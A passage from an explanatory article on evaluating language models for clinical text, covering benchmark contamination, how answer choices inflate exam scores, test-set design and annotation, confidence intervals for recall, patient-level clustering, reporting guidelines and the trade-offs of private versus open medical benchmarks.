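| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The results fit that interpretation, but they aren't good evidence that the models memorized test items. In the study's example, "None of the other answers" replaces the original answer, "Reassurance". A model that had memorized "Reassurance" would choose the new option because the memorized answer was missing. A model that had memorized only the letter would also be right if the new option had the same letter as the old one.

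More likely, the models were choosing the most plausible of the listed options. That strategy works when the right answer is listed, but fails when the model has to reject every specific option. Suppose a model rates the right treatment as much more plausible than the second-best one. It will answer the original question correctly even if it wrongly rates the second-best treatment as acceptable. In the changed version, the same error leads it to choose the wrong answer.

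The changed questions may also be harder for people, but no human test-takers answered them for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops in score. Such reasoning is now standard in leading models, so the larger drops in the table are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

These experiments suggest that memorized items add a little to the scores of leading models on old benchmarks, though nobody has measured how much. The answer choices add much more. The scores on new Spanish questions must come mostly from knowledge and the use of the answer choices, because the models could not have memorized those exams.

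### From exam questions to patients' notes

Even if a model gets a high exam score entirely through knowledge, the exam tests only part of what reading a patient's notes requires. An examiner has already picked out the relevant facts for each question. In a hospital record, the model may have to find one instruction in a long discharge summary, work out a local abbreviation, or notice that today's note repeats a problem the patient no longer has. For example, a model can correctly answer exam questions about how warfarin works but miss the line telling the patient to have a blood test on Thursday.

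GPT-4o answered 85% of the original questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues, but its strict F1 for marking problems, treatments, tests and drugs in sample medical reports was only 0.60. The F1 was low largely because a model can't infer from medical knowledge where the annotators' phrases begin and end.

Exam scores don't reliably rank models on more realistic tasks either. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a comparison published in *Nature Medicine*, in which Gemini came first on US licensing exam questions with 97.4%. In realistic, open-ended medical conversations, which still differ from hospital notes, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%.

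Fewer than 5% of papers evaluate language models on real patient data, Suhana Bedi says in an interview reposted in beSpacific's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. Bedi's team built 35 benchmarks based on tasks that clinicians had verified. Most models, including those that reason at length, struggled with the administrative and decision-support tasks.

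## How should a clinical NLP evaluation be designed and read?

Models can score far lower on patients' records than on medical exams. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that Mass General Brigham built from hospital notes, case reports and consultations. The best models scored 44.8% on its tasks, compared with about 92% on medical exams. How informative such a score is depends largely on how the test was built.

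### Building the test

Builders should split the notes by patient and by date. Suppose a hospital has notes from 2020 to 2026 and wants to test on those from 2025 onwards, because the model will have to read future notes. Many patients have notes from both periods. Deleting these patients' earlier notes from the training set keeps each patient on one side of the split. Dropping these patients from the test set would also do this, but would leave mostly new patients and few with long records.

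At least two people should label each test note independently. The released file should include every annotator's label as well as the final one, along with each annotator's profession and the guideline version. If the budget covers double annotation for only some notes, a minimum number of positive cases per label would be a better target than a fixed percentage, which can leave too few cases. Alex and colleagues had about 10% of the brain scan reports from three Scottish health boards labelled twice. In Grampian, one pair of annotators both labelled 26 reports, and another pair both labelled 24. At Grampian's rate of 97 findings per 100 reports, 26 reports contain about 25 findings, an average of roughly one for each of the 24 labels.

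Once the data are labelled, an outside expert should relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If 4 of 100 sampled items have errors, the error rate for the whole set is likely between about 1% and 10%.

Language models can provide a cheaper but narrower check. For *MedHELM*, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for reference answers containing information that the model under test never received. It flagged fewer than 5% of answers in three of the five datasets checked. Excluding the flagged answers didn't change the models' ranking, partly because the language models that graded the responses used the reference only when necessary.

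Notes from a second institution are worth including, even if there are only one or two hundred. The same annotators should label the notes from both institutions under the same guidelines, preferably mixed together, so that differences in labeling can't explain a gap in scores.

Finally, builders should record which models could have been trained on the text. For each note, they need the date it was written, the date outsiders first had access and the terms of that access. For each model, they need the date its training data ends and any known training on the source. Notes written after a model's training data ends are the safest choice, although they may contain paragraphs copied from older notes.

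### Leaving out data a model may have seen

With such a record, researchers can recalculate their results without the suspect datasets. Zoellin, Merk and György (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, did this for 34 image models on 39 tasks, such as grading diabetic eye disease. They first dropped every dataset that any model's developers had documented using in pretraining. In a second analysis, they kept only datasets that require a person to approve access, because developers who gather images from the web are unlikely to have obtained them.

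The main findings stayed the same. RetiZero, the model with the highest risk of exposure, still ranked near the top, and models that had probably trained on web images did not consistently drop in rank on the restricted datasets. This makes exposure a less likely explanation for the results, but an advantage that all the models share would not show up in the rankings, and removing datasets also changes the mix of tasks.

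The second analysis would fail for much clinical text. Access to MIMIC requires an approved application, so the rule would class it as low risk, but developers of clinical models routinely apply for it and pretrain on it. For clinical notes, documented use in pretraining is a better guide to risk. In the comparison of T5 with Clinical-T5, dropping every dataset drawn from MIMIC would have left no benchmarks.

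### Testing on local notes

A hospital should test a model on its own notes before using it. The number of positive notes, such as those that mention a fall, determines how precisely the test can measure recall. If true recall is r and the test has n positive notes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[r × (1 − r) ÷ n]

With a recall of 0.90 and 100 positive notes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 100) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many positive notes. The last two columns show how many randomly chosen notes staff would have to read to find enough positive ones.

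| Positive notes | Margin of error | Notes to read if 20% are positive | Notes to read if 2% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 points | 150 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 6 points | 500 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 3 points | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The hospital should decide beforehand what result it needs. If it requires a recall of at least 0.85, finding 90 of 100 positive notes is not enough, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. Finding 360 of 400 would meet the requirement, because the larger sample narrows the interval to between 0.87 and 0.93.

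The formula gives too small a margin when counts are very low. The software that Alex and colleagues tested found all seven lobar microbleeds (tiny bleeds in the outer brain), so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a system with a true recall of 60% would also find all seven about 3% of the time. Alex and colleagues advise caution with any label that has fewer than 30 cases.

Reading only the notes the model flags is much quicker, but it measures precision and not recall, because the missed cases are among the unflagged notes. Suppose 200 of a ward's 10,000 notes mention a fall. The model flags 180 of these and 490 others. Staff read all 670 flagged notes and a random 1,000 of the 9,330 unflagged ones, and find two missed falls. This suggests about 19 misses in total and a recall of 0.91. Because the estimate rests on only two misses, the true total could be anywhere from about 2 to 67,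 and recall from 0.73 to 0.99.

### Why one patient's notes belong together

All these margins assume that each note is a separate piece of evidence. Notes about one patient often repeat the same sentences, so a model that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. The effective number of notes is approximately

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of notes per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two notes from the same patient. If 100 positive notes come from 25 patients with four notes each, and ρ is 0.5, the test is worth only 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 separate notes. The margin for a recall of 0.90 grows from 6 points to 9.

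Researchers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping instead. They draw notes at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have a new set of the same size. They recalculate the score on that set, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing single notes treats the four notes about one patient as independent results, which makes the interval too narrow. Researchers should draw patients and include all of a patient's notes each time that patient is drawn. For RadQA, that means resampling ten patients, which is too few for a reliable interval.

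### Repeating the test

A model's performance at one site can shift over time as the hospital changes its templates or the provider changes the model. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) warns of this shift and criticises "single-point estimates that proclaim universal validation".

Two kinds of repeat test can separate these causes. When the provider updates the model, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored notes, so any change in score comes from the model. It can also run the unchanged model on newly labelled notes at regular intervals, so any change beyond chance comes from the notes or their labels. The second test needs large samples. If each round has 100 positive notes, the difference between two recalls of about 0.90 has a margin of error of 8 points, so the hospital could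 easily miss a fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

### Reading a claim from start to finish

Suppose a paper reports that a model pretrained on MIMIC scored 87.5% on a task built from MIMIC notes, and a general model of the same size scored 86.0%. The task has three equally common labels and 1,400 test items, each labelled by one annotator. In a pilot study, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78. The paper concludes that pretraining on notes improves a model's understanding of clinical text.

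The lead of 1.5 points is 21 of the 1,400 items. To judge whether it could be due to chance, readers need to know how many items only one of the models got right. Suppose the clinical model alone was right on 81 and the general model alone on 60. The margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(81 + 60) ÷ 1,400, or 1.7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −0.2 to 3.2 points. If the counts were 46 and 25, the lead would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.3 to 2.7. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two scores.

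If one model alone is right on 81 items and the other alone on 60, a test with the same rate of disagreement would need about 3,500 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. Bedi and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that each MedHELM benchmark could detect with that probability. It was 1.5 points for assigning billing codes to MIMIC-IV notes, 3.7 for PubMedQA and 8.7 for an n2c2 task on matching patients to clinical trials. MedHELM still ranks models by the share of comparisons they win, counting a lead of any size as a win.

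Wrong labels could also account for the clinical model's 21-item lead. A kappa of 0.78, the same as in MedNLI's pilot study, means that the annotators agreed on about 85% of items. If their errors were independent and fell equally on the two wrong labels, each annotator was right about 92% of the time. With one annotator per item, about 110 of the 1,400 labels would be wrong, five times the size of the lead. The clinical model might have gained its 21 items by repeating errors common in the training labels. However, the kappa does not show that either model has reached a ceiling.

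Checking this explanation doesn't require relabelling the whole test, because a corrected label changes both scores equally where the two models give the same answer. Experts need to relabel only the items on which the answers differ, without knowing which model gave which answer. These are the 141 items that only one model got right, plus any that both got wrong in different ways. This shows which model is more accurate on the test, but measuring each model's accuracy would also require relabelling a random sample of the remaining items.

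The table lists the main remaining explanations and one test for each. If the lead persists in that test, that explanation alone can't account for it.

| Possible explanation | Added test |
|---|---|
| Chance in the selection of test items | A test with about 3,500 items |
| A lucky fine-tuning run | Repeated fine-tuning of both models with different random starting points |
| More pretraining for the clinical model | Further pretraining of the general model on an equal amount of ordinary text |
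| Credit for repeating wrong labels | Blind relabelling of the items on which the models differ |
| Exposure to the test notes | New notes from the Boston hospital, written after the pretraining data ends |
| Familiarity with the Boston hospital's style | Notes from a second hospital, labelled under the same rules |

It is best to test on the second hospital's notes first, if there are enough of them. If the lead persists there, neither Boston's style nor exposure to the test notes can explain it. If the lead disappears, the new Boston notes can help separate those two explanations. Its return on these notes would suggest style; otherwise, exposure or chance is more likely.

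Until someone runs these tests, the evidence shows only that one model got 21 more items right on one test from Boston, which is much less than the paper claims.

### What the reporting standard asks for

Following TRIPOD-LLM, the guideline by Gallifant and colleagues, would give readers some of the information they need to assess such a claim. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. All studies should report the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and evaluation, and the model's name, version and last date of training. Comparing these dates shows whether the test text could have been in the model's training data. Studies with annotators should also report how many there were, their background, how closely they agreed, and what share of the data more than one of them labelled.

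The guideline covers what researchers should report, not how they should run an evaluation. A study with one annotator and data from one hospital can satisfy it by saying so. Researchers who test someone else's model can also state that its training details are unavailable, which leaves it unknown whether the model saw the test data in pretraining.

Many studies omit even the simpler details. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between late 2022 and the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of use and 41.1% the full prompts. After the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline first appeared online in July 2024, the share giving the version barely changed and the share giving full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence against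 the guideline, because the later period lasted only five months and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before they could have read it.

### Private tests, open tests and their costs

The published version of MedHELM, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks: 16 public, 7 that require approval and 14 private. The team withholds the private sets partly to protect patients and partly to keep the text out of training data. Outside researchers can submit a model, which the team runs in its own secure environment and then publishes the scores. A model that does well on the public sets but badly on similar private ones may have trained on the public ones.

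Warner and colleagues object that nobody else can replicate results on restricted data, and they built their suite, Medmarks, entirely from 30 open benchmarks. Open data also lets outsiders check the labels. Outside researchers found the errors in MedCalc-Bench because they could download it and recalculate the answers. A private set with as many errors could keep producing misleading rankings for years. One compromise is to publish a random sample of the private items, remove those items from the private test, and let independent clinicians audit the rest on site.

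Open data also makes it easier to check how stable a score is. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, twice with the answer options shuffled. On M-ARC, a small set of medical reasoning questions, Grok 4's highest and lowest scores were 11 points apart, compared with only 2 points when they repeated the test with the options in the same order. But shuffling can't show whether a model has already seen the questions, which is the main risk with an open test.

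Running the models is fairly cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimate that testing nine models on 35 benchmarks cost at most $11,739. About 62% of that paid for a jury of three language models to grade the written answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This comparison favours the jury, because the researchers measured the jury against the clinicians' average rating but each clinician against other individual clinicians. It also covers only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury's agreement is 0.10 to 0.69.

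Expert time is the larger expense. At two minutes a note, reading the 5,000 ward notes needed for a margin of 6 points would take one person about 167 hours, and having two people annotate each note would double that. A hospital can save money by testing the model only on the task it plans to use it for.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps such as searching a record and ordering tests, will probably cost more to evaluate. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the steps as well as the final answer, so an agent that reaches the right diagnosis after an unnecessary scan would lose points. Because clinicians can reasonably take different safe routes, agents would be scored against a range of acceptable practice, which expert panels would define and update as medicine changes. This requires simulated clinical settings and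 continuing work by experts. It is still a proposal, without evidence that such scores predict how agents perform on a ward.

New tests also go out of date quickly because guidelines change, the best models reach the top of the scale, and public items end up in training data. Test developers can replace some items every year, but a model may then score lower either because the new items are harder or because it had seen some of the old ones in training. Running an unchanged older model on both versions helps to separate these explanations. If a current model drops from 80% to 76% and the older model also drops four points, the new version is probably harder. If the older model's score stays the same, the current model may have seen some of the old items. The older model's training data must end before either version became public, or its own score could be inflated in the same way.
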